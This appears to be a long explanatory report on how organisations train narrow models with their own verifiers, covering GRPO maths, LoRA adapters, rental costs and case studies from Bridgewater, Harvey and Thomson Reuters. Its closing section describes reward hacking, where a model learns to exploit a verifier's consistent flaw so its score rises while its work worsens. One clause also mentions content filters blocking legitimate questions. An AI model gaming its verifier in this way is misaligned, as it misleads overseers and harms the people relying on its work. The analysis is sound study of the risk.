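Live questioning is harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly, for example through a blackboard talk. Fortnow also suggests that an AI could interview candidates to test how well they understand their own research, but suspects that departments would feel queasy about this.

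## How does a group train a model with its own verifier?

Suppose the housing association wants a model to check repair contractors' invoices against their contracts. The model should decide whether to pay or query each invoice, and name the clause behind any query. Training the model can be fairly cheap. Most of the work comes earlier, when staff decide what counts as a right answer and measure how often existing models already give one. They may find that they don't need to train anything.

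### Collecting tasks and agreeing on answers

The association starts with real invoices and everything a member of staff would consult, such as the contract, the work order and the tenant's report. The collection should be as messy as the job, with scanned pages and contracts amended twice. Corbitt (2025), in *How to Train Your Agent*, says two hard problems come up every time, building a realistic environment and getting the reward right. Corbitt's company, OpenPipe, trained an assistant to answer questions using a person's email. It couldn't ask a thousand people for their inboxes, so it used about 500,000 emails that became public in the court case against the energy company Enron. A rented model read 20 emails at a time and wrote questions that those emails answered. After removing the unrealistic ones, the team had a few thousand questions with known answers.

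The association can work backwards in the same way, by taking a correct invoice and raising the hourly rate or adding a call-out fee that the contract excludes. It then knows exactly what is wrong with the invoice. The association can easily produce many planted errors, but they are probably simpler to spot than real ones, so the collection also needs invoices in which staff found real mistakes.

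Past payments are a poor answer key, because the association will have paid some invoices it should have queried. Two officers should therefore judge a sample independently. Suppose they judge 200 invoices and agree on 180, or 90%. That sounds high, but if each of them queried 15% of invoices at random, they would still agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

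κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so these officers are well short of a shared standard.

The 20 disagreements are worth discussing one by one. Some will be mistakes, but others will show that the officers follow different rules. For example, one officer may always query a second call-out within a month, while the other pays it if the fault was new. The association then has to choose a rule, write it down and repeat the measurement on new invoices.

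Any remaining disagreement among the officers limits what a model's score can mean. If they still disagree on 5% of invoices, a model that matches one officer's answers 97% of the time isn't clearly better than one that matches them 95% of the time. The association may prefer to leave the disputed kinds of invoice to people.

### Writing the verifier

Microsoft's *Outcome-driven learning systems* (2026), a post about the company's tools for businesses, suggests using a rubric for this sort of job to check whether the agent (a model that uses tools and works in several steps) reconciled the invoice to the contract, cited a real clause and stayed within policy. A program can compare the decision with the agreed answer, recalculate the total and look up whether clause 14.2 exists, but a person, or another model with a rubric, has to judge whether the clause supports the query.

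OpenPipe also used a model as its judge, but gave it the known answer, so it only had to decide whether the assistant's answer matched. Even then, the team had to adjust the judge until it was well calibrated about what counted as correct. The association's staff should read a sample of what their verifier passes and fails before relying on it.

The score can also reflect things other than correctness. OpenPipe gave a little extra credit for about eight of them, including finding the answer in fewer steps, and scored a wrong answer well below "I don't know". According to Corbitt, the trained model made up answers less often than any rented model the team had tried.

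The association can choose such scores to match the risk it will accept. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and referring the invoice to an officer scores 0. If the model is right with probability *p*, deciding scores *p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.8. Training then favours referring any invoice that the model has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. Lowering the penalty from 4 to 1 would lower the threshold for deciding from 80% to 50%.

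### Setting tasks aside and scoring existing models

The association divides its invoices before anyone tries to improve a score. With 1,500, it might use 1,000 for training and 200 for comparing versions, and keep the last 300 for a single test at the end. All invoices under one contract belong in the same set, because otherwise a model could do well on the test just because it learned that contract during training.

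The locked pile guards against choosing a version that scored well by luck. Staff might try twenty useless changes to the instructions, each of which leaves the model right 80% of the time, and test every version on the same number of invoices, 100. If luck affects each score independently, the best of the twenty will typically score about 87%. Staff would keep that version and believe they had improved the model. A final test on 300 unused invoices from the locked pile would measure its accuracy to within about 4 or 5 percentage points.

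The association can now run several existing models on the 200 comparison invoices. In *Modern Post-Training*, Brown (2026) recommends that even groups that never train a model build such tests, to find out whether a job needs an expensive model. The same tasks, tools and verifier can also produce the reward for training. Brown's employer, Prime Intellect, sells training.

### Improving the instructions first

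If no model scores well enough, the next step is to rewrite the instructions, add worked examples, or give the model a tool that finds the right contract. Corbitt recommends getting the best possible performance this way before any training. Doing so exposes bugs, such as a search tool that can't reach half of the files, which are much more frustrating to find during a training run. The improved instructions may also make training unnecessary. His advice to try something else first deserves some weight, since his company, OpenPipe, builds tools for reinforcement learning.

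Microsoft gives the same advice, and says that a customer-support agent's rubric score rose from 0.60 to 0.92 without training. A program called the agent optimizer scored the agent, proposed better instructions, skills and tool descriptions, and kept the best. Microsoft sells the optimizer, and its post doesn't say how many tasks were in the test or how well a person could have done by rewriting the instructions by hand. The agent also started out "bare", which left plenty of room for easy gains. The result shows that instructions can matter a great deal, but not how much a team that had already written them carefully would gain.

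SkillOpt, a stricter method from Microsoft's research arm, edits a single document of written instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on held-out tasks. Microsoft reports that the model scored more than 20 percentage points higher across six benchmarks with the document than without it. Unlike trained weights, the result is a readable text file, which the association's officers could correct and give to another model.

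Microsoft suggests changing the weights when a group wants a model that is faster and cheaper to run, or one that it fully owns. The association might also do it because the model still makes too many errors with the best instructions.

### How attempts change the weights

The usual method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the field's word for the model in training. Once the verifier has scored a group of attempts at the same invoice, the training program compares each score with the rest of the group. Attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, gets an "advantage" of

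Aᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores)/(standard deviation of the group's scores).

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failures less likely, and it pushes three times as hard on each pass as on each failure.

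The comparison matters because a pass on a hard invoice means more than a pass on an easy one and may reveal a method worth repeating. PPO, an older technique, compares each score with a prediction from a second model, which is typically about as large as the first and also has to be trained. GRPO uses the group's average instead of a prediction, which saves the memory the second model would need.

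Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the unhelpful steps in a passing attempt along with the useful ones. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step separately, but that requires a verifier that can judge unfinished work.

The program then adjusts the weights to increase, averaged over all the tokens,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A).

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model made the attempt, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, training stops pushing up the probability of a token from a good attempt once it is 20% more likely than it was, and stops pushing down the probability of a token from a bad attempt once it is 20% less likely. This keeps a few attempts from changing the model too much. DeepSeek updated the weights only once per batch, so ρ was still 1 and the limits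 had no effect. They matter when the attempts come from older weights. Brown says that Prime Intellect often trains on attempts from a version of the model about sixteen updates old, so that one slow attempt doesn't hold up the rest.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. For a group in which a share *p* of the attempts pass, the advantages work out as

+√((1 − *p*)/*p*) for a pass and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a failure.

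If only one answer in eight passes, it gets +2.65, and if only one fails, it gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation roughly triples the pushes in a group with one pass, but only doubles them in a group with four. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little. The bias helps if the rare pass is a real discovery, but does harm if the verifier passed it by mistake. Some later versions change this step. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that three popular methods differ mainly in how they use the standard deviation: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero.

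### Tasks that always pass or always fail

The formula also shows why the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. If all eight scores are the same, each equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives 0/0, which training programs treat as an advantage of zero.

This happens often. If the model passes a task with probability *p* and makes *G* independent attempts, the chance that they all get the same score is

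*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

*Where Groups Split* (2026) uses this formula to choose tasks. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all pass or all fail is under 1% if the model is right half the time, 43% if it is right 90% of the time, and 92% if it is right 99% of the time. Larger groups help, but at 99% even 64 attempts will all pass 53% of the time. The formula is symmetrical, so a task the model gets right 1% of the time is as unhelpful as one it gets right 99% of the time.

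The problem also grows as training succeeds, because more tasks become easy. *DAPO* (2025) deals with it by generating attempts for more tasks than it needs, discarding the groups in which every attempt got the same score, and refilling the batch. The model reached the same performance in less time, but the discarded attempts still took compute. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) surveys ways to avoid generating them. Before training, the POLARIS method removes tasks that the model solves in all eight of its attempts, and at the end of each stage it removes those the model solves more than 90% of the time. The GRESO method becomes more likely to skip a task each time in a row that all the attempts at it get the same score.

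A small group can do this by hand. The association would run its base model eight times on each of the 1,000 training invoices and count the invoices with mixed results. If the model always passes on 700 and always fails on 100, about 200 are useful for training. The association should check the 100 failures, since the agreed answer may be wrong or the model may lack a document it needs. If neither is true, the association can plant easier versions of the same errors and train on those first.

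### Limiting drift from the base model

A model that trains on nothing but invoices could lose other abilities, or start to produce odd text that happens to score well. GRPO therefore usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this training began. For each token, let *x* be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is

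β(*x* − ln *x* − 1),

where β sets its strength. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they separate. If training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, then *x* is 0.5 and the part in brackets is 0.19. At 0.8, it is 0.64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and set β to 0.04, so the reward could still change the model a good deal.

Training favours a change only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. When all the attempts at an invoice get the same score, only the penalty changes the weights, and it moves the model slightly back towards the base model. A large β would preserve the base model's general abilities but also its errors on invoices. Many developers now set β to zero and rely on held-out tests to catch damage. The association could do that too, as long as its tests also cover ordinary work, such as writing a polite letter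 to a contractor.

### Learning from failed attempts

Attempts that all fail still contain information. If an agent asks for clause 14.2 and the contract database replies that there is no such clause, that reply says something about how contracts work, but GRPO trains only on the tokens that the model wrote. At Microsoft Research, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, proposed using the replies as well. Their agents worked in a computer terminal, typing commands and reading what came back. ECHO trains the model to predict the terminal's replies to its own commands, by minimising

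loss = GRPO loss on the model's own tokens + λ × prediction error on the terminal's tokens.

The method needs no extra attempts and very little extra computing, because the model has already processed the environment's replies to choose its next command. In one episode that Microsoft recorded, these replies made up 89% of the usable tokens.

Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO with plain GRPO on three starting models, training each for 500 steps on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors. On 100 held-out tasks like those in training, using ECHO instead of GRPO raised the success rate from 54.9% to 63.7% for one model, from 60.3% to 65.0% for another and from 63.5% to 73.1% for the third. On TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public test, the rate rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for a model with 8 billion weights and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with 14 billion.

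Microsoft says that ECHO roughly doubles success on the second test. That leaves out the third starting model, which had already learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations and rose only from 7.64% to 7.87%. The doubling is also based on few successes. The test has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, and the smallest model had 23 successes instead of 12 out of 445 attempts. The gains on tasks like those in training are better evidence, though less informative about unfamiliar work.

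The weight λ has to be chosen carefully. The researchers used 0.05 and found that at 0.2 a model could end up issuing commands whose results were easy to predict but useless. Microsoft reports that another open model collapsed even at 0.05 but was stable at 0.005. Nobody has shown that ECHO helps with invoices, where many of the replies would be passages from contracts. Training on those passages might also teach the model to repeat confidential text.

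### Training a small add-on

Changing every weight in a model takes far more memory than running it, because the program must store several extra numbers for each weight. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that full training usually needs about ten times as many processors as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter.

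A model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed number, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has one column and A has one row, which makes an adapter of "rank" 1, they have 8,192 numbers between them. At rank 32, they have 262,144, or 1.6% of the original. B starts out as all zeros, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. The finished adapter is a file of tens of megabytes, according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, and one server can hold many adapters for the same base model.

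Thinking Machines found that for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, adapters did as well as full training even at rank 1, the setting that trains the fewest numbers. The company attributes this to how little information the training supplies, since a pass or fail carries at most about one bit. In one experiment, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for that model had 3 million numbers to store them in.

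By the same reasoning, one pass through the association's 1,000 invoices, with eight attempts at each, supplies at most 8,000 bits. That may be enough to teach the model a habit, such as always checking the rate before the total, but it is far too little to teach it the contents of hundreds of contracts, which it will still need to look up.

Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it benefits from this result. But it published its methods, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the findings with free software, adding that LoRA uses only about 67% of the computing that full training does. The reinforcement learning experiments all used mathematics with exact answers, so the result may not hold for a task that depends on a rubric. LoRA does worse than full training at teaching a model to imitate a very large set of examples. Beginners can also get its settings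 wrong, such as the size of each update, which should be about ten times larger than in full training. *Structure Over Scale* found that enlarging the adapter by raising its rank past a certain point made GRPO training collapse, and the model didn't recover.

### Renting the machines

A group doesn't need its own graphics processors. Thinking Machines offers a service called Tinker, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported was open to everyone from December 2025. As Thinking Machines' *Tinker* explains, the customer writes the training loop and runs it on an ordinary computer, while the service does the heavy calculation on its own machines. For the association, one round might look like this:

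1. The loop picks 32 invoices and calls `sample`, and the service returns eight attempts at each.
2. The association's own verifier scores the 256 attempts.
3. The loop calculates the advantages and sends them back with `forward_backward`, and the service works out how each number in the adapter should change.
4. The loop calls `optim_step`, and the service makes the change.

Every few rounds, the loop also scores the model on the comparison invoices and calls `save_state` to save a copy of the model. The association stops training when the score on those invoices stops improving, even if the training score is still rising. It then tests the model once on the locked pile.

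Under this arrangement, the customer chooses the tasks and rewards. The verifier can stay on the association's computer, but the invoices and contracts have to go to Thinking Machines because the model must read them. The customer can download the finished weights and run them elsewhere. Tinker trains only adapters, and only for the open-weight models on its list. Microsoft and the hosting company Baseten offer services with the same main calls as Tinker, which should make it easier to move a training loop between providers.

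Environments have had no common format, so a group that changed its training software often had to rebuild its practice tasks. OpenEnv, a shared format meant to fix this, requires each environment to respond to three commands. For the association, `reset` would load a new invoice and clear the workspace; `step` would carry out an action, such as opening a contract, and return the result; and `state` would report the environment's current state. Any training program that supports these commands can use the environment.

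Microsoft's *The durable asset is the loop you own. OpenEnv is its protocol* lists Hugging Face, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Meta's PyTorch team among the other participants. It predicts that OpenEnv could become as widely used for training agents as the Model Context Protocol is for connecting models to tools. Microsoft has a stake in that forecast, although Brown also says that Prime Intellect's software works with OpenEnv. The format covers only the connection between the parts, so it doesn't help a group decide what a good answer is. An association could use OpenEnv to move its verifier easily from one service to another even if the verifier is poor.

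### What it costs

Tinker charges separately for the text a model reads, the text it writes and the text it trains on. Suppose the association goes through its 1,000 training invoices three times with eight attempts at each, or 24,000 attempts in all. If each attempt involves reading 6,000 tokens and writing 2,000, and training covers all 8,000, the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* for November 2026 give these totals, before any discount for repeated text:

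| Base model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Price to train on a million tokens | Estimated cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | $1.46 | $360 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 | $380 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 | $1,160 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $32.00 | $8,200 |

A model's size is a poor guide to the price of training it. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines makes, has 66 times as many weights as the smallest model in the table but costs about the same to train, partly because it uses only a small share of them for each token. A group is unlikely to get everything right in one run, so it should budget for several.

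Real projects cover a similarly wide range of costs. Corbitt estimated that the email assistant, which used a model with 14 billion weights, took about $80 of processor time and a week's work by an engineer who already knew the field. Brown says that a thousand training steps on GLM-5, a very large open-weight model, take three days on 28 machines and cost about $50,000 at rental prices. That run was for long programming tasks, which use far more text than an invoice does.

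Groups with some technical skill can rent processors directly. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that for small models Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting processors, though Huynh's employer, Beam, is a competitor of Tinker. A group that rents would also have to set up and maintain the training software, which could easily use up the savings.

OpenAI is phasing out another option, a service that lets customers train its o4-mini model against graders they define. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* sets the price at $100 an hour, so a four-hour run costs $400 plus the fees for any OpenAI model that does the grading. OpenAI closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and existing ones can't start new training after 6 January 2027.

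For a job like the association's, staff time is likely to cost much more than computing. If an officer needs ten minutes to judge an invoice, 1,500 invoices take 250 hours, and a second opinion on 200 of them takes another 33. At $40 an hour, the total is about $11,300, roughly thirty times the cost of the cheapest run in the table. The association could reduce the bill by planting more errors or by starting with a few hundred invoices. It needs only the 200 comparison invoices to find out whether better instructions would be enough.

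## Do such models beat the ones that can be rented?

The computing needed to train a model for a narrow job can cost as little as a few hundred dollars, so many groups could try it and publish the results. Few have, and most published results come from companies that trained the model themselves or sold the training.

The hedge fund Bridgewater has one of the best-documented successes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six routine tasks, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, and where the boilerplate in an email begins. Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, they would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about share prices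 falling after he threatened China with tariffs.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with the investors only about half the time when given instructions that only stated the task. With detailed instructions from Bridgewater's experts, who also redefined some of the tasks, the models scored in the mid-70s. The best scored 78.2%, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as OpenAI's GPT 5.5. Bridgewater then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, on documents that its investors had helped to label. The trained model scored 84.7% and cost 13.8 times less to run.

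Better instructions account for about 25 of the roughly 35 points between 50% and 84.7%, so the full gap overstates the effect of training. The trained model beat the best rented one by 6.5 points.

Even that lead depended on unusual skill. Standard GRPO training brought Qwen to only 73.5%, so a group that stopped there would have paid for a model worse than GPT 5.5 with good instructions. Bridgewater made three further changes, including devoting each batch of training examples to one task and rotating through the six. Removing any one of the changes lowered the score to between 72% and 75%.

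Bridgewater first bought its labels from vendors whose staff weren't experts, and many of the labels were wrong. To find the mistakes, it trained a model on those labels and sent its experts only the examples where the model's prediction differed from the label it was trained on. This saves a lot of expert time but misses any mistake that the model has learned to repeat.

Bridgewater doesn't report how many documents were in the test, how often two investors agree, or what the labels cost. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes that the figures come from an internal evaluation. Thinking Machines, which published the figures, sells the service that Bridgewater used for training.

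### How large a difference is convincing?

The size of the test matters because a score on a sample is only an estimate. If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* test items, the standard error of that score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A score of 85% on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be from 80% to 90%. A rented model's score of 78% on 200 other items would be slightly less certain. Two equally good models would differ by chance by 6.5 points or more about 9% of the time.

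Testing both models on the same items helps, because only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose the trained model gets 13 more of the 200 items right. If it alone is right on 20 and the rented model alone is right on 7, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. If the counts are 33 and 20, the lead is still 13, but a lead at least that large would happen by chance about 10% of the time. A firm reporting a comparison should therefore publish these two counts as well as the scores. If Bridgewater used 200 documents for each of its six tasks, or 1,200 in all, its result is very unlikely to be due to luck.

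Readers also have to allow for unpublished results. Suppose twenty firms each train a model that is right 80% of the time, the same as the rented one, and compare the two on separate samples of 200 items. By chance, about two of the firms will find their own model ahead by 5 points or more. If only those two announce their results, the public record will contain two successes and no failures. This is a real concern because vendors of training services choose which customers' results to promote, although nobody outside knows how many failures there have been.

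### Specialists that general models overtook

Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has lost such a lead before. OpenAI's *Harvey* describes how the two companies added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of American case law to a custom model. Lawyers at ten large firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

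That advantage didn't last. Harvey (2025) reported that in less than a year, seven general models had overtaken its original system on BigLaw Bench, a test Harvey wrote. The general models ran inside Harvey's software, with its adjustments, so lawyers using a plain chatbot might not have seen the same improvement. Sacra's investment research report *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) says the overtaken system was Harvey's fine-tuned legal model and that Harvey stopped presenting itself as the maker of one. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), leading general models scored 90% on the test by February 2026, up from 60% in 2024.

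In 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights that it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on several standard financial tests.

Case law and most financial text are public, or similar to text that is, so the makers of general models could catch up by training bigger models on more data. They can't train on Bridgewater's labels, which record what its own investors find interesting, so Bridgewater's lead may last longer. Bridgewater also says that newer models were improving only slowly on its tasks, and that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 but was only marginally more accurate. But those are two models from one company, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

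### Harvey's second attempt

In 2026 Harvey began training its own models again, with one called Tenet. Harvey started from Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and built about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short request from a partner, a folder of documents and a rubric averaging 50 pass-or-fail criteria. Another open-weight model applied the rubrics. Training used about 150 graphics processors for two months. At an assumed $4 an hour for each processor, that would cost roughly $860,000, not counting the time of the lawyers who helped write the tasks.

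Harvey tested Tenet on its own Legal Agent Benchmark, or LAB, where a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI, which supplied the training service, reports in *Post-Training Kimi K3 with Harvey for Long-Horizon Legal Work* that Tenet completed 19.7% of the tasks and Kimi K3 completed 10.8%. Tenet cost $5.92 per task, and Kimi K3 cost $5.62.

Scoring this way makes small improvements look large. If a model meets each of 50 criteria independently with probability *q*, it completes the task with probability *q*⁵⁰. Raising *q* from 95.7% to 96.8% therefore raises the completion rate from about 11% to about 20%. A lawyer who was going to check the draft anyway would find 1.6 missed points on average instead of 2.2, which is a useful improvement but a smaller one than the near-doubling of the completion rate suggests.

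The test also has only 120 tasks, so Tenet completed about 24 and the base model about 13. Harvey measured Tenet's score itself but took the base model's from Vals AI, an independent tester with a slightly different set-up. Such differences affect scores. Vaquill's *Claude Fable 5* notes that the same rented model scored 11.25% at Vals and 13.3% at Harvey. On a related test of contract work, Tenet's lead was 2 percentage points, or one task out of 50.

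Harvey also reports gains on tests that other companies wrote, which would normally be better evidence. On a set of corporate law tasks from Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3 scored 58.8%. But Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it in its own software, so training accounts for only about 6.5 of the 15 points. Mercor also helped produce Tenet's training data. The cleanest comparison is a contract negotiation test from Crosby, where Tenet scored 55.5% and the base model scored 49.3% in Crosby's standard set-up.

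Competing models have improved quickly. In May 2026, Harvey (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to complete more than 10% of LAB. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon led in November with 27.1%. Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, and Tenet isn't listed. Because the test was revised, these scores aren't directly comparable with Tenet's 19.7%. As a rough estimate, Tenet would score about 22% if it gained as much from the changes as Kimi K3 did. That would put it level with Inkling 2 Small, an open-weight model with no special legal training that costs $1.23 per task.

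Which model ranks best also depends on how a test scores errors. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for work that contains a serious invented fact. GPT-6.2 Astra is twelfth on the Vals list but second on this one, behind Astra for Law. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) describes Astra for Law as a version of OpenAI's general model set up for lawyers. Providers can specialise too, and their customers can benefit without training anything.

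Harvey's results on narrower jobs are more encouraging, though it wrote these tests as well. It trained another open-weight model to pull facts out of as many as 10,000 documents and enter them in a table with citations. The model scored 12.1 points higher than the strongest rented models on citation quality and 3.6 points higher on answer quality, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. Another job was reviewing the files of a company up for sale. New software that let a model delegate reading to helpers raised the share of criteria it met to 46.1%, from 43.8% for the best earlier set-up. Training the model to use that software raised the share to 60.1%, mainly because the model learned to delegate more.

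### What $40 million buys

A far more ambitious project is described in Chen, Parker and colleagues, in *Thomson*, a technical report from the publisher Thomson Reuters, which worked with Imperial College London. They retrained all the weights of Qwen3.5-397B for law, tax and journalism, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The final run cost under $450,000, but the whole programme, including staff, experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million. These are some of its scores, with those of a newer open-weight model and a rented one for comparison:

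| Test | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.8 (rented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |

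Legal and other experts preferred Thomson's answers to those of five rented models in 53% to 62% of comparisons, and preferred the rented model's in about 30%. But on law, its main subject, Thomson scored only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2, which anyone could download instead of spending $40 million on their own model. Thomson clearly improved on its base model, but half of its average gain came from long documents and political neutrality, and it got worse at coding and slightly worse at factual accuracy.

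Thomson Reuters kept the knowledge and software it built and expects to retrain future open-weight models faster, which may well justify some of the money it spent. A group that didn't plan to retrain future models would have done nearly as well by waiting for GLM-5.2.

### Models for a country or a community

Political neutrality changed more than any other score in the table, which supports the argument that a group should be able to choose its own values. The base model scored 51.5%, and two other Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored below 35%. A joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College trained an intermediate model for its values, and that model scored 85.3%. So a group that objects to what a base model has learned can change it substantially. But it may not need to, since the rented model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.3%. Somebody also has to define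 "neutral", and here the trainer chose how to test it.

Switzerland's Apertus has a different purpose. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. They trained it from scratch on text in more than a thousand languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and published the weights, the code and the means of reconstructing the training data. On general tests its larger version, with 70 billion weights, was roughly level with a model of the same size that Meta had released more than a year earlier, and well behind the best rented models. Apertus gives a school or canton a model whose training outsiders can inspect, but it offers little to a school that mainly wants better answers.

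Communities whose language or law general models cover poorly have more reason to want their own model, but they may also start further behind. *JFinBench* (2026) tested models on 321 questions from that year's Japanese financial certification exams. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 percentage points below Claude Fable 5. Yet Kimi's developer reports that it beats GPT-6 Astra on a leading test of programming in a computer terminal. Developers of open-weight models have apparently concentrated on programming and less on subjects like Japanese finance. Giving the models tools cut the gap to about 4 points, so a group could close much of it without any training.

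### How far behind are open-weight models?

The gap between open-weight and proprietary models varies a great deal by task. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 came third out of twenty models on questions about companies' annual reports, though content filters in models served by Chinese providers blocked some legitimate questions. *FinGREAT* (2026) found open-weight models competitive at retrieving financial evidence, but less accurate overall at classifying what they found. On the Vals legal test, several open-weight models beat the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

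A weak base model limits what training can achieve. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a small model fine-tuned for finance scored 15.8% at finding errors in financial documents, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. That was better than its base model, but still very poor. Training on related skills, such as answering questions or summarising, didn't improve the ability to find errors.

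Training can also fit a model too closely to one set of tools. *FinanceHarness* (2026) tested open-weight models trained to do research on the live web. When these models had to search a fixed collection of documents instead, they fell behind the best general systems, mainly because they cited their sources less well. They could still search, but they wrote their reports in the style their training had rewarded.

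### Where local training seems to pay

In both Bridgewater's tasks and Harvey's document tables, the work is narrow and comes in large volumes, an expert can judge an answer quickly, and the standard is specific to the organisation or the format it needs. An exact verifier also helps. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites, for example, a Databricks model that was trained to turn questions into database queries and outperforms much larger models. Training looks like a poor investment when the goal is broad professional reasoning or knowledge that is already public, because general models are improving at both without the group's help.

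Even then, training isn't the only way to improve an open-weight model. Fireworks AI's *Open Source Agents, Frontier Advisors* reports that on 100 tasks from LAB, reinforcement learning raised one model's average score from 0.863 to 0.886. In a separate experiment, another open-weight model completed six more tasks when it could consult a rented model, at an additional cost of $246 in total. Fireworks sells both approaches, and the two measures aren't directly comparable. But a group could try having its model consult a rented one in an afternoon.

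Volume often determines whether lower running costs justify training a model. A fund that reads a million documents a year at 5 cents each would cut its bill from $50,000 to about $3,600 with a model that costs 13.8 times less to run. A housing association that checks 5,000 contractors' invoices a year at 10 cents each spends only $500. If labelling 1,000 invoices for training takes $6,700 of staff time, the association would need more than 13 years to recover that, even if the trained model cost nothing to run. Training a model would make sense only if the best rented one, with good instructions, still makes mistakes that cost the association more than the labelling.

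## How can a group's own verifier mislead it?

A group that trains its own model usually uses the same verifier to supply the reward during training and to measure the result. If the verifier has a consistent flaw, the model can learn to exploit it and will then score well on the final test, because the test has the same flaw. A housing association, for example, could see its model's score rise for weeks while the model got worse at the job.

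### How many accepted answers are right?

Suppose the association trains a model to explain why it should query a contractor's invoice, and uses a second model to judge whether the clause cited supports the query. At first, the model is right on only 20% of its attempts. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 190 of the 200 right answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. Only 190 of the 270 accepted answers, or about 70%, are right.

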